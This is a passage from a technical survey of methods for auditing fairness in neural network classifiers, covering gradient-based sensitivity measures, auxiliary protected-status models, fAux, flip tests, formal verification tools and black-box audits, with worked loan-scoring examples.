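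Maughan and Near list three limits of their measure. It ignores proxies, and in their network the most influential feature on average was relationship status, perhaps because it reveals sex. It describes a single point, so a slightly different person may have a very different sensitivity. Its scale varies between models, so a value of 0.1 may be low for one network and high for another.

### The worst slope nearby

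Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, tried to fix the second problem. Their method uses *n* noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, but takes the largest slope instead of the average, because an auditor wants to know the worst case:

$$\max_{i = 1,\dots,n} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}(x + \xi_i)\right|, \qquad \xi_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

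Suppose $x_3$ in the loan score from the first section recorded sex instead of district. For the applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $20,000, the slope along $x_3$ is zero because the second hidden unit is off. Where that unit is on, the slope is −10. If the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, the unit is on for about 19% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad would give about −1.9. The maximum absolute slope is 10 if the unit is on for even one copy, which is almost certain with 50 copies. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit would be on for only about four copies in a million, and the smoothed gradient would miss the effect just as the plain gradient does.

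The number of copies also matters, because drawing more can raise the maximum but never lower it. Ngong and colleagues also point out that a random sample can easily miss the steepest places when there are many features.

No dataset records which individual predictions are unfair, so the researchers created their own labels. They trained one network normally and another with a method meant to keep its predictions from revealing the protected attribute. They labelled the first network's prediction for a person "unfair" if the second network's prediction was different. With ordinary fully connected networks, this happened for 16% of the test cases in Adult and 31% in COMPAS. The researchers call these labels a crude approximation.

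The average sensitivity was higher for the "unfair" predictions on both datasets, although the two distributions looked much alike on COMPAS. Smoothing changed little, which suggests that these networks' slopes were already fairly smooth. The smoothed measure was only modestly accurate at telling "fair" from "unfair" predictions, and Ngong and colleagues warn against using it to make automated decisions.

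One result supports checking individuals even after a company has corrected a model for group differences. Most predictions from the corrected networks had low sensitivity, but one network still had high sensitivity for a cluster of people. An audit of approval rates could miss this cluster, although nobody could check whether those predictions were unfair.

### A second model to find the proxies

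Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, dealt with proxies by training a second network, the *protected status model*. It predicts a person's protected status from the same features that the audited model uses. Its gradient shows which features carry information about status near that person. With *s* for the status model, the new measure is

$$PS(x) = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right| \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

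A feature adds to the total only if it affects both the decision and the predicted status. Suppose district is the only feature in the loan score that predicts race, and the status model's slope along it is 0.3. Where the score falls by ten points per unit of the district feature, the sensitivity is 0.3 × 10 = 3, even though race is not an input to the score.

The company needs to know people's protected status to train the second model but not to check new applicants. Maughan and colleagues suggest recording the average sensitivity on test data and raising an alarm when a new prediction's sensitivity far exceeds it. An expert would then make the decision, or a backup rule would apply. The individual terms of the sum show which features to investigate.

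They present the measure as an approximate test of counterfactual fairness. A status model may learn correlations that are not causal, so they expect false alarms. But they argue that the test will not miss violations if the status model captures the correlations correctly and the gradients are smooth. The second condition fails in the loan example, where the applicant with a debt of $20,000 gets a sensitivity of zero even though the district can affect the score.

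If the protected attribute is among the inputs, the status model can predict status perfectly by copying it, without learning any proxies. An auditor who wants proxies to count should probably leave the attribute out of the status model's inputs.

The absolute values also hide which group benefits. *Forward Composition Propagation for Explainable Neural Reasoning* (Grau, Nápoles and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that avoids this by tracking each feature's positive or negative role through the layers without using gradients.

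### How well it detects unfair predictions

Maughan and colleagues first tested the measure on artificial data with a known bias. They made women 25% of the people with a positive outcome and 75% of those with a negative one. They trained one classifier on these data and another on data in which gender was random, and again treated disagreement between the two as a sign of unfairness. Sensitivity was much higher, on average, for people the classifiers disagreed about.

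For real data, they trained the second classifier on a dataset that contained every person twice, once with the true protected attribute and once with the opposite one, with the same outcome both times. The table shows the AUC averaged over 30 trials. Here, the AUC is the chance that a random person on whom the classifiers disagree has a higher sensitivity than a random person on whom they agree, so guessing would give 0.5.

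| Dataset and attribute | 10 passes through the training data | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Adult, race | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The measure clearly contains some information about where the classifiers disagree, but the results varied a lot between trials, especially on Adult.

It is uncertain how much of this information concerns fairness. Two networks trained on somewhat different data disagree mostly about people close to the decision boundary. The predicted probability also changes fastest there, so even a measure that used no information about sex or race would probably score above 0.5. A useful control would be to train two networks on the same data with different random seeds and test how well prediction sensitivity predicts the disagreements between them.

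The experiment on real data also can't show that the protected status model catches proxies, which is the model's main purpose. Changing a person's recorded sex doesn't change their occupation or relationship status, so the supposedly fair classifier can still discriminate through those features. If both classifiers do so, they agree, and the prediction is labeled fair. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that in some apparent errors the measure may be right and the label wrong.

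They also say that journalists and other third parties cannot use the measure, because it requires the weights of both models. That is a little too pessimistic, since a model's numerical scores are enough to estimate its gradient. *MAFT* (2024) uses such estimates to search for discriminatory cases without access to the weights. An outsider would still need data on people's protected status to train the second model.

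### Measuring the sensitivity of text classifiers

In text, sex is rarely a separate input. It shows up in words such as "she" and, less directly, in words that occur more often in texts about women. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, adapted the measure to this setting. For a classifier with *K* classes, they define *accumulated prediction sensitivity* as

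$$P = w^\top J\, v, \qquad J_{k,i} = \left|\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The table *J* holds the absolute slope of each class's probability along each input. The weights *w* set how much each class counts, and the weights *v* set how much each input counts. The weights are non-negative and each list adds up to 1, so *P* is a weighted average of the entries of *J*.

Suppose a text has three words, "she studied nursing", each represented by one number, and the slopes averaged over the classes are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If *v* puts all its weight on "she", *P* is 0.4. If a protected status model instead gives the words weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, because "nursing" also suggests a woman, *P* is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.39. In the real method, each number in a word's embedding has its own slope.

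Krishna and colleagues used two datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies, from which a classifier predicts one of 28 occupations. Jigsaw Toxicity contains Wikipedia discussion comments, which a classifier labels as toxic or not. For each dataset, crowd workers judged whether 900 of the classifier's wrong predictions were biased. At least three workers judged each prediction, and the majority judgment was used. Choosing only wrong predictions made biased cases more common, and about half were judged biased. The workers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 on the biographies and 0.47 on the comments, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

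The comparison included a direct test that swaps gendered words, such as "she" for "he", and measures how far the output moves. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the human judgements:

| Measure | Bias in Bios | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, all words weighted equally | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Swapping gendered words | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Slopes, weights from a list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
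| The same, multiplied by the embeddings | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| Slopes, weights from a protected status model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| The same, multiplied by the embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The status model helps noticeably. It gave weight to words such as "social", "architecture" and "cheated", which carried information about gender in these datasets but would not appear on any list of gendered words. Still, a correlation of 0.441 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the judgements. The measure in the first row has no information about gender, yet it correlates at 0.206 with judgements of gender bias, so part of the association in the other rows probably comes from how sensitive the classifier is in general.

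The correlations are evidence that the measure can find predictions people would find objectionable, which is useful to a company deciding what to review first. They do not show that slopes measure dependence on gender better than swapping does, because the workers saw a text and a prediction, but not what the classifier would have predicted for the same text about a man. A worker would reasonably suspect bias if the classifier predicted "nurse" for a woman who went to medical school and practises dentistry, but the classifier might make the same mistake about a man. Swapping the gendered words tests this directly, although it leaves subtler clues to gender in place.

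The results depend heavily on the quality of the status model. When Krishna and colleagues removed half of the female examples from its training data for the biographies, the correlation dropped to 0.259, below that of swapping. When they used a status model trained on one dataset to audit the other, the best variant still beat swapping, with correlations of 0.365 on the biographies and 0.238 on the comments, but it had no clear advantage over a word list. They recommend the list when a good status model isn't available. They also say that the absolute value of *P* is hard to interpret, so it is best used to compare two models with the same inputs and classes.

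### What the theorems establish

Krishna and colleagues also connect their measure to formal definitions of fairness. Their first theorem says that if a model satisfies statistical parity, and *v* gives weight only to the protected features, then *P* is zero. For the proof, they take statistical parity to mean

$$f(x_p, x_l) = f(x_p', x_l) \quad \text{for all } x_p \neq x_p'$$

where $x_p$ stands for the protected features and $x_l$ for all the others. This says that the output does not use the protected features, and the theorem follows at once, because a function that ignores an input has a slope of zero along it. But statistical parity normally means equal rates of favourable decisions, which is a different condition.

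In one of their own examples, an employer considers years of education, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and hair length, which averages 2 for men and 10 for women, with a variance of 10 in both groups. The employer hires anyone whose education and hair length add up to more than 11. This model doesn't use gender, so it meets the theorem's condition and *P* is zero. Yet the employer hires about 82% of the women and 18% of the men.

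A model can also hire men and women at equal rates while being sensitive to gender. If the model subtracts 8 from every woman's hair length and lowers the hiring threshold from 11 to 7, it hires half of the men and half of the women, but its sensitivity to gender is not zero because it uses gender. The theorem is therefore false if statistical parity has its usual meaning.

Their remedy for the first case is to include the effect of gender on hair length through the chain rule:

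$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\, \text{gender}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\, \text{hair}} \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{hair}}{\partial\, \text{gender}}$$

In their data, the last factor is about 8, so the measure is no longer zero. The correction is sensible, but someone has to notice the proxy and estimate the factor.

The second theorem concerns individual fairness. If the outputs for any two people differ by at most *L* times the distance between them, *P* is at most *L*. This is because when one input changes slightly, the change in the output divided by the change in the input is at most *L*. No slope can therefore exceed *L*, and neither can a weighted average of slopes.

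The choice of distance weakens this result. Krishna and colleagues use a standard mathematical distance over all the inputs, so two people who differ only in sex are some distance apart, and their predictions may differ accordingly. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) instead describes similarity in terms of non-sensitive features, which makes these two people identical.

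Both theorems show that *P* is low if the model is fair. An auditor who finds a low *P* for particular people and wants to conclude that the model is fair would also need the converse of each theorem, which Krishna and colleagues do not prove. A slope of zero at one point doesn't rule out a different output for the other group.

### fAux

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, at the research institute Borealis AI, built the chain rule into the test itself. They consider a model fair if its prediction barely changes when the protected attribute changes, together with everything that the attribute influences:

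$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right| = \left|\nabla f \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right| \leq \delta$$

The auditor can compute ∇*f*, and δ is the tolerance. But the second factor, the effect of the protected attribute on the features, is normally unknown because finding it would require a causal model.

fAux replaces this factor with an estimate from an *auxiliary model*, which does the same job as a protected status model. The auxiliary model *s* predicts the attribute from the features, so the method has to run it backwards. Many different changes to the features would raise the predicted attribute by one unit. fAux picks the smallest, which points along the auxiliary model's gradient:

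$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a} \approx \frac{\nabla s}{\lVert \nabla s \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{so the test is} \qquad \frac{|\nabla f \cdot \nabla s|}{\lVert \nabla s \rVert^2} \leq \delta$$

Unlike prediction sensitivity, this formula lets effects cancel. Consider the loan applicant whose score rises by 10 for each unit of income and falls by 10 for each unit of debt, and two possible auxiliary models:

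| Gradient of the auxiliary model (income, debt) | Prediction sensitivity | Implied change in income and debt | fAux |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | 4 | +3 and −1 | 40 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 4 | +2.5 and +2.5 | 0 |

In the first row, one group has more income and less debt, and both raise its score. In the second, the group has more income and more debt, and their effects on the score cancel. Prediction sensitivity is 4 in both cases, but fAux differs between them.

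However, the estimated causal step can be very inaccurate. In the hair-length data, women's hair is 8 units longer on average. If half the sample are women and the auxiliary model outputs the exact probability that a person is a woman, its slope is 0.2 at a hair length of 6 and about 0.03 at a length of 10. fAux would estimate the effect of gender on hair length as 5 units for the first person and 33 for the second. The "smallest" change also depends on the units used to measure each feature.

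Castiglione and colleagues propose two variants. *fAux+NG* scales both gradients to length 1, so that only their directions matter, and *fAux+IG* replaces the gradients with integrated gradients. Scaling solves the problem of tiny gradients in the auxiliary model, but it discards the size of the audited model's gradient. A model that hardly responds to any feature can therefore get the highest possible score if its small gradient points in the wrong direction.

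### Tests with a known answer

Castiglione and colleagues built artificial datasets from pairs of real ones so that they would know which predictions were unfair. One dataset in each pair supplied the outcome and the features that predict it, and the other supplied the protected attribute and its features. They combined the records so that outcome and attribute were correlated, as past prejudice might make them. They then trained models of the data that could generate, for each person, a counterpart with a different protected attribute, and compared the audited model's predictions for the two.

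They combined the two datasets' features either by placing them side by side, which keeps the features related to the attribute separate from the rest, or by multiplying every feature from one dataset by every feature from the other, which mixes them completely. The table averages the published results over the four datasets of each kind. The scores are average precision, which is 1 if a test ranks every unfair prediction above every fair one.

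| Test | Features side by side | Features mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall steepness of the model | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Steepness, weighted by a linear auxiliary model | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Unfair Map | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| FlipTest | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| fAux | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| fAux+NG | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| fAux+IG | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| True causal step | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unfair Map searches around a person for similar people who get a different prediction. FlipTest trains a generative network to turn members of one group into matching members of the other. The last row uses the real effect of the attribute on the features, which is known because the data are artificial.

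This is the strongest evidence for gradient-based auditing, because the labels come from changing the attribute rather than from disagreements between models or opinions. The last row suggests that a local slope can indicate unfairness very accurately when the causal step is known. The basic version of fAux does much worse on mixed features, where it performs worse than FlipTest, so the two variants are essential. However, the tests suit fAux, since the unfairness always comes from the kind of historical correlation it was designed to detect.

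On real data, Castiglione and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained to be fair. fAux separated the two kinds better than the other tests did on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, and on a bank marketing dataset, with age as the protected attribute. They also ranked features by how strongly they act as proxies for the protected attribute. fAux+IG beat FlipTest at this on all three datasets tested, but the ranking uses only the auxiliary model, so it does not measure anything about the decisions. fAux needed roughly 5% of FlipTest's parameters and 10% of its training time.

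According to the fAux paper, the test needs an accurate auxiliary model and works less well when the audited model's gradients are extremely large. It was sometimes no better than guessing when the correlation between outcome and attribute was weak, which limits its use for confirming that a model is nearly fair. The paper also cautions that the test covers only historical bias and not, for example, errors in the labels.

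### Work since 2025

Researchers appear to have done little with the per-decision monitor since 2022. Gradients remain common in fairness research, but mostly for other purposes. *FairLint-DL* (2026) uses them to find inputs for which a network's predictions vary most with the protected attributes, and to locate the layers most involved. Two other papers use training gradients, which describe changes to a network's weights rather than to a person's features. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) places conditions on these gradients so that training never makes a fair network unfair. *Grad2Fair* (2026) looks for separate clusters in them, as a sign that the network learns differently about different groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), on hate speech detection, notes that other researchers have challenged the use of input-based explanations to detect bias at all.

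Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) develop the case for auditing with gradients most directly in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. They argue that derivatives suit protected attributes with many possible values, such as age, because comparing every pair of ages is impractical. They also distinguish between direct and indirect effects. In their COMPAS example, age may affect the predicted risk of reoffending through the number of prior offences, but not directly.

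The slope along a route is the product of the slopes of its steps. If each extra year of age brings 0.1 more prior offences, and each prior offence adds 5 points to the risk score, the slope along that route is 0.5 points per year. A fair predictor must have a slope of zero along every forbidden route and match the slopes in the real data along every permitted one. When the forbidden route is a direct effect, Edström and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists only if the permitted feature's effect on the outcome doesn't depend on the protected attribute. If prior offences predict reoffending more strongly for younger people, no predictor can meet both requirements.

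Their method starts with an ordinary network $f_0$ and adjusts it to reduce

$$\text{change in predictions} \;+\; \lambda_1 \lVert \nabla_{\text{forbidden}} f \rVert_1 \;+\; \lambda_2 \lVert \nabla_{\text{permitted}} f - \nabla_{\text{permitted}} f_0 \rVert_1$$

The method needs second derivatives, so they recommend a smoother activation function than the ReLU.

A simulation by Edström and colleagues shows why the last term matters, and why an auditor should check the slopes along other features as well as the protected attribute. The true outcome was −*X* + *Z* + *W*, where *X* is protected and correlated with *Z* and *W*. When they penalised only the slope along *X*, it rose from −1 to about 0, as intended. But the slopes along *Z* and *W* fell from about 1 to about 0.5, because the network used them to recover part of the effect of *X*.

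On COMPAS, Edström and colleagues treated race, sex and age as protected. The version that gave equal weight to both penalties preserved the permitted effects much better than the alternatives but had slightly larger forbidden slopes. They then changed each person's recorded race or sex and measured how much the score changed. For versions with little or no weight on the permitted effects, small slopes went with small changes in the score. For the version with equal weights, the slope and the actual change differed noticeably. They conclude that small derivatives do not generally guarantee small differences for a two-valued attribute, and they recommend changing the attribute directly when that difference is what matters.

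## The case for auditing fairness by testing and verification

An auditor can test whether a person's recorded sex affects a decision by changing that entry and running the model again. People who favour this approach want an audit to examine decisions over many inputs, and ideally to prove that a property holds for all of them, instead of measuring how sensitive the prediction is at a single input.

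### The flip test

A *flip test* changes only the protected attribute and compares the two decisions. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, define a violation as a pair of valid inputs with

$$C(p, n) \neq C(p', n), \qquad p \neq p'$$

where *p* stands for the protected attributes, *n* for all the others and *C* for the decision.

Suppose $x_3$ records sex, with 1 for women. The earlier loan applicant, with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $20,000, then scores 70 as a man and 65 as a woman. If the lender approves scores above 68, the flip test detects the difference, even though the man's slope along $x_3$ is zero. If the lender approves scores above 50, the test detects no difference for this applicant because both scores pass. But with that lower cutoff and a debt of $30,000, a man needs an income above $50,000 and a woman needs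 one above $60,000, so flipping the sex of an applicant whose income is between those amounts would change the decision.

Auditors therefore test many people, but this can still miss violations. Huang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people from a dataset and changed their protected attribute at random. For four of the eight networks trained on bank marketing data, altering a person's age changed 0% of the decisions. A more systematic search found violations in all four.

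### Proving that no pair exists

*Verification* either finds a violating pair or proves that there is none. *Correct-By-Construction* distinguishes local fairness, which covers inputs close to those of particular people, from global fairness, which covers the entire input space.

A common technique is to give two copies of the network the same *n* but different *p*, and use a solver to find the largest possible difference between their outputs. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, write this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Fixing all of these variables fixes the activation pattern of both copies and leaves an ordinary linear problem. If the largest possible difference is at most 0.05,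 no change in the protected attributes can move anyone's score by more than five percentage points. The search is hard because two copies of a network with 50 hidden units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, and the solver has to rule out nearly all of them without trying them.

A cheaper method computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, layer by layer. The price is that some questions stay open, as an example adapted from Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, shows:

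$$f = 1 - 0.1\max(0,\, x_1 + 6x_2) - 0.1\max(0,\, x_1 - 6x_2)$$

The model accepts a person if *f* is at least 0. Let the protected attribute $x_1$ range from 0 to 2 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1. Each unit then lies between 0 and 8, so the method bounds *f* between −0.6 and 1, which doesn't rule out a refusal. But *f* never falls below 0.2, so the model accepts everyone in this range. The lower bound is too low because the method sets both units to 8, which would require $x_2$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

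### Moving from region to region

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use the linear regions directly. They give each person a certificate, a distance ε. Anyone whose other features lie within ε of that person's should get the same decision, whatever their protected attribute. The procedure builds on an earlier algorithm, GeoCert:

1. Fix the protected attribute at one value and start in the region, or polytope, that contains the person.
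2. Measure the distance to each of its flat sides, including any decision boundary, and put the sides in a queue with the nearest first.
3. Take the nearest side. If it is a decision boundary, stop and record the distance. Otherwise enter the polytope behind it and add the new sides to the queue.
4. Repeat for every value of the protected attribute and report the smallest distance.

Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one unit, so the next linear formula is easy to obtain.

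Suppose the lender approves scores above 50. If our applicant is a man, the nearest side is the border at a debt of $30,000, which is 1 unit ($10,000) away. It isn't a decision boundary, so the search crosses it. The decision boundary in the first polytope is 1.41 away, but the one in the second is 1.39 away, so a search confined to the applicant's own linear region would give the wrong answer. If the applicant is a woman, the nearest decision boundary is 0.83 away and the search stops immediately. The certificate is 0.83, or about $8,300 of combined change in income and debt.

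GeoCert solves a small quadratic optimisation problem to get the exact distance to each side. FairProof measures the distance to the whole plane that contains the side, which takes only simple arithmetic and never overestimates the distance to the side. The simplicity matters because the company must also supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that it computed the certificate correctly from weights it committed to in advance. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. On the German Credit data, generating a proof took 1.17 minutes per person on average, for tiny networks with two hidden layers and at most ten hidden units in total.

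The main algorithm as printed measures the distance for each value of the protected attribute separately and fails to check that the decisions agree. With a cutoff of 68, our applicant gets the loan as a man but not as a woman, so the certificate should be zero, but the two distances are 0.14 and 0.17. An auditor should therefore run a flip test first.

Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, had earlier used the regions to measure unfairness across a population. Their method passes the whole input space through the layers and produces two lists of polytopes, one covering everyone the model would accept as a member of group 1 and the other everyone it would accept as a member of group 2. For each pair of polytopes, one from each list, a linear program checks whether they overlap. With $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ for the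 two acceptance regions, the main measure is in essence

$$P(x \in \rho_1,\, x \notin \rho_2 \mid \text{group 1}) + P(x \in \rho_2,\, x \notin \rho_1 \mid \text{group 2})$$

Each term is the share of a group that would lose a favourable decision by switching groups. In the loan example, men with a debt of $30,000 and an income between $50,000 and $60,000 count towards the men's share. If nobody knows how the features are distributed, the volume of the mismatched regions can replace the shares. In 11 of 16 trials, the same model was the fairest by both measures.

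This answers a question that can't be answered from any number of slopes, but the method doesn't scale. It calculates the shares by dividing the input space into a grid, and 11 continuous features with ten intervals each already give 10¹¹ cells.

### Searches since 2025

*Fairify* (2022) is the usual baseline in recent work. It splits the input space into parts, removes the units that don't matter in each part, and passes the remaining network to a solver for logical and arithmetical conditions.

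Huang and colleagues use *concolic testing*, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The program runs the network on a real person's data and records the conditions that determine whether each unit is on or off. It then uses a solver to find a value of the protected attribute that would reverse one of these conditions, runs the network on the new input, and repeats until the decision changes. This is another way of moving between activation patterns, limited to those reachable by changing only the person's protected attribute.

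They tried it on 25 networks:

| Data and attribute | Networks | Violations found by concolic testing | Violations found by Fairify | Time for successful concolic searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 12 | 12 | 8 | 33 seconds to 45 minutes |
| Bank, age | 8 | 8 | 7 | 33 seconds to 10 hours |
| German Credit, sex | 5 | 3 | 4 | 34 to 68 seconds |

Concolic testing found violations in more networks than Fairify, but it also had more time, because Fairify was limited to 30 minutes per network. Concolic testing took longer than that in two of the five networks where only it succeeded, although the times aren't strictly comparable. Its two unsuccessful searches on German Credit ran for about 15 and 17 hours, yet Fairify found a violation in one of those networks, so a long search that finds nothing is weak evidence of fairness.

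A version of the method that uses two copies of the network can in principle prove fairness by checking every pattern. To test it, Huang and colleagues took the five German Credit networks and set all the weights on age to zero. It was clear from the weights that age no longer had any effect, but the method proved this within 30 minutes for only two of the five networks, and one of those proofs took 29 minutes and 58 seconds.

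Concolic testing was more useful for checking networks that others had tried to repair. Retraining had reduced the share of decisions that changed in random flip tests from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, but concolic testing still found a violation in each of the three retrained networks after four to seven hours.

HyFair, a tool by Akash and colleagues, goes beyond comparing pairs. It holds a person's unprotected features fixed, tries every combination of protected attributes, and counts the different outcomes. Each outcome is a five-percentage-point band of predicted probability, so the maximum is 20. A solver first finds a violating pair, and a random search then looks for people with more outcomes. In six of the twelve Adult networks, HyFair found cases with all 20, meaning that a person's predicted chance of a high income can be anywhere from under 5% to over 95% depending on the protected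 attributes alone. In the Bank networks, the highest counts ranged from six to nine. A pairwise test would count all of these cases as violations without showing which are the worst.

HyFair also found its first violation much faster than Fairify in most networks. On the first Adult network, for example, it took half a second on average, compared with 82 seconds for Fairify.

HyFair's certificates of fairness are less reliable than its counterexamples. An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network twice, but has to trust the software for a certificate. Akash and colleagues report that HyFair certified two Bank networks as fair, but in their own comparison Fairify found violations in both, as did Huang and colleagues. Different definitions of fairness can't explain the conflict for one of the networks, because the outcomes Fairify found were spread over at least four bands on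 average, well beyond HyFair's tolerance of five points. Perhaps HyFair treated a search that found no violation as proof that none exists.

### Which pairs count as similar?

Every proof depends on a definition of similar people. The strict definition allows only the protected attributes to differ. Ma and colleagues also describe a relaxed one, in which each of the other features may differ by a small amount. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, measured how much this choice matters for two small networks trained on the Adult data. The table shows the share of people for whom their tool could prove that all similar people get the same decision, and the average time per person:

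| Allowed difference in other features | 24 hidden units | 50 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89%, 0.8 s | 87%, 0.7 s |
| 0.01 | 87%, 0.9 s | 86%, 2.6 s |
| 0.05 | 69%, 2.2 s | 71%, 22 s |
| 0.10 | 22%, 5.5 s | 27%, 99 s |

An auditor could report either 89% or 22% for the same network. The lower figure doesn't show that most people face discrimination. Even if a network ignored the protected attribute, people close to the cutoff would still get different decisions after small changes in their other features. FairProof's distance has the same weakness, since an applicant who barely qualifies gets a low certificate from even the fairest model. In both cases, the result mixes unfairness with closeness to the cutoff. To separate the two, an auditor would need to compare it with the result when only the other features vary.

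The strict definition avoids this problem, but checking it for one person and a two-valued attribute needs no proof, because we can run the network once with each value and compare the outputs. Verification is worth doing when it covers a range of people, but it then becomes slow. The tool doesn't yet support networks with attention, so it can't verify language models.

### What decisions alone can establish

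An auditor without the weights can still run flip tests, or can compare approval rates between groups. Pitsiorlas and colleagues show how many queries the comparison of rates takes. After each query, their method decides whether to stop by calculating

$$\Lambda_t = \log \frac{\text{highest likelihood with a gap above } \delta}{\text{highest likelihood with a gap of at most } \delta}$$

The audit reports a violation once a gap above the tolerance δ fits the data at least 16 times as well as a smaller gap, and compliance once a smaller gap fits at least 4.75 times as well. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, and a lender has approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A gap above five points fits these data about 10 times as well as a smaller gap, so the audit continues. If the same approval rates held for 130 men and 130 women, it would fit about 19 times as well, and the audit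 would stop and report a violation.

With this tolerance, an Adult network with a gap of 17 points failed the audit after 191 queries on average. A network trained on US census survey data, with a gap of 9 points, needed 2,349 queries on average, and a quarter of its audits were still inconclusive after 4,000. When the auditor could see the raw score, before the S-shaped curve is applied, the average fell to 708. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the two thresholds as working rules, with no exact guarantee on the error rate.

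A network can pass a fairness audit under one criterion and fail under another. *Equal opportunity* compares approval rates between groups only among people who have the favourable outcome, such as a high income. One Adult network, trained to satisfy statistical parity, had a gap of 0.4 points overall but 32 points among people with high incomes. Equal opportunity is also harder to audit because fewer people qualify for the comparison. For an Adult network with a gap of 7.5 points on this criterion, only 20% of the audits detected the violation, and the rest were inconclusive.

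These audits can show that outcomes differ between groups, which is what matters under some laws, but not whether the model used the protected attribute or why it made a particular decision.

### Finding out what to repair

Supporters of explanations reply that a failed test does not show which features to repair. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of purely statistical tests in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, although they too verify fairness by sampling. They record how sampled inputs pass through selected features and hidden units, and estimate the probability of moving from each state to the next. If the gap between groups is too large, they look for features or units whose states differ most between the groups and also lead to the outcome in question. For income prediction, they found that capital gains was the most important feature.

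They then adjusted the weights of the ten most sensitive units. For a network trained on German Credit, this reduced the gap between age groups from 17 to 11 points, which was still above their tolerance of 10. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.5%. The diagnosis evidently helped, but it didn't identify everything that needed fixing.

HyFair explains its findings with rules. It samples people similar to those with many different outcomes, and trains a decision tree to separate the most extreme 5% from the rest. One of the resulting rules covers people who work between 39 and 64 hours a week, are not married, and meet certain conditions on job type, country and capital gains. Akash and colleagues compared these rules with LIME by changing the features each method identified and counting how many different outcomes remained. HyFair's rules led to a larger reduction in 14 of 18 networks, but in three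 of those 14 the advantage was only 0.1 outcomes. The comparison also suits HyFair better, because its rules describe where scores depend heavily on protected attributes, whereas LIME explains why one person's score is high or low. Akash and colleagues had to pool many LIME explanations to find where that dependence occurs.

Akash and colleagues retrained the networks on the violations they had found, but this often increased the largest number of different outcomes. In one Adult network, the share of tested inputs with a violation rose from 57% to 81%.

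Ma and colleagues accept that testing for unfairness or proving it does not repair a network, but their repair method, ProF, works without identifying which features are responsible. It calculates limits on the outputs for everyone similar to a given person, trains the earlier layers to bring those limits closer together, and then solves for new weights in the last layer that guarantee the same decision for the whole group. On four datasets, it removed about 96% of the unfairness on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. This weakens the argument that repair requires an explanation. However, repairing a network still doesn't provide reasons to a rejected applicant who asks for them, or to a reviewer who has to judge whether the remaining features are legitimate grounds for a decision.

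## How large the linear regions are

An exact local formula holds only inside the applicant's linear region, so its value as an explanation depends on how much that region covers.

### Counts in trained networks

Some of the clearest evidence about this problem comes from supporters of exact formulas. In 2020, Sudjianto and colleagues trained networks on four datasets and counted the regions that contained at least one training example:

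| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Share with one example or one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | 1,600 | 1 | Four of 40 units | 64 | Not reported |
| Simulated rings | 1,600 | 2 | Four of 40 units | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | About 400 | 13 | Two of 20 units | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO home equity credit | About 7,900 | 35 | Four of 40 units | 7,423 | 98.2% |

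The last column counts regions that hold a single example or, for the rings and the credit data, only examples with the same outcome. The FICO data had about 7,900 people in 7,423 regions, so at least 6,900 of them must have had a formula that applied to no one else in the data. Sudjianto and colleagues accept that reading the coefficients directly makes sense only for regions with enough examples. Their mortgage network had only ten hidden units, and its largest region held about a third of the loans.

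Image classifiers show the same pattern. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, Sattelberg and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of images shared a region with another image, even in simple networks.

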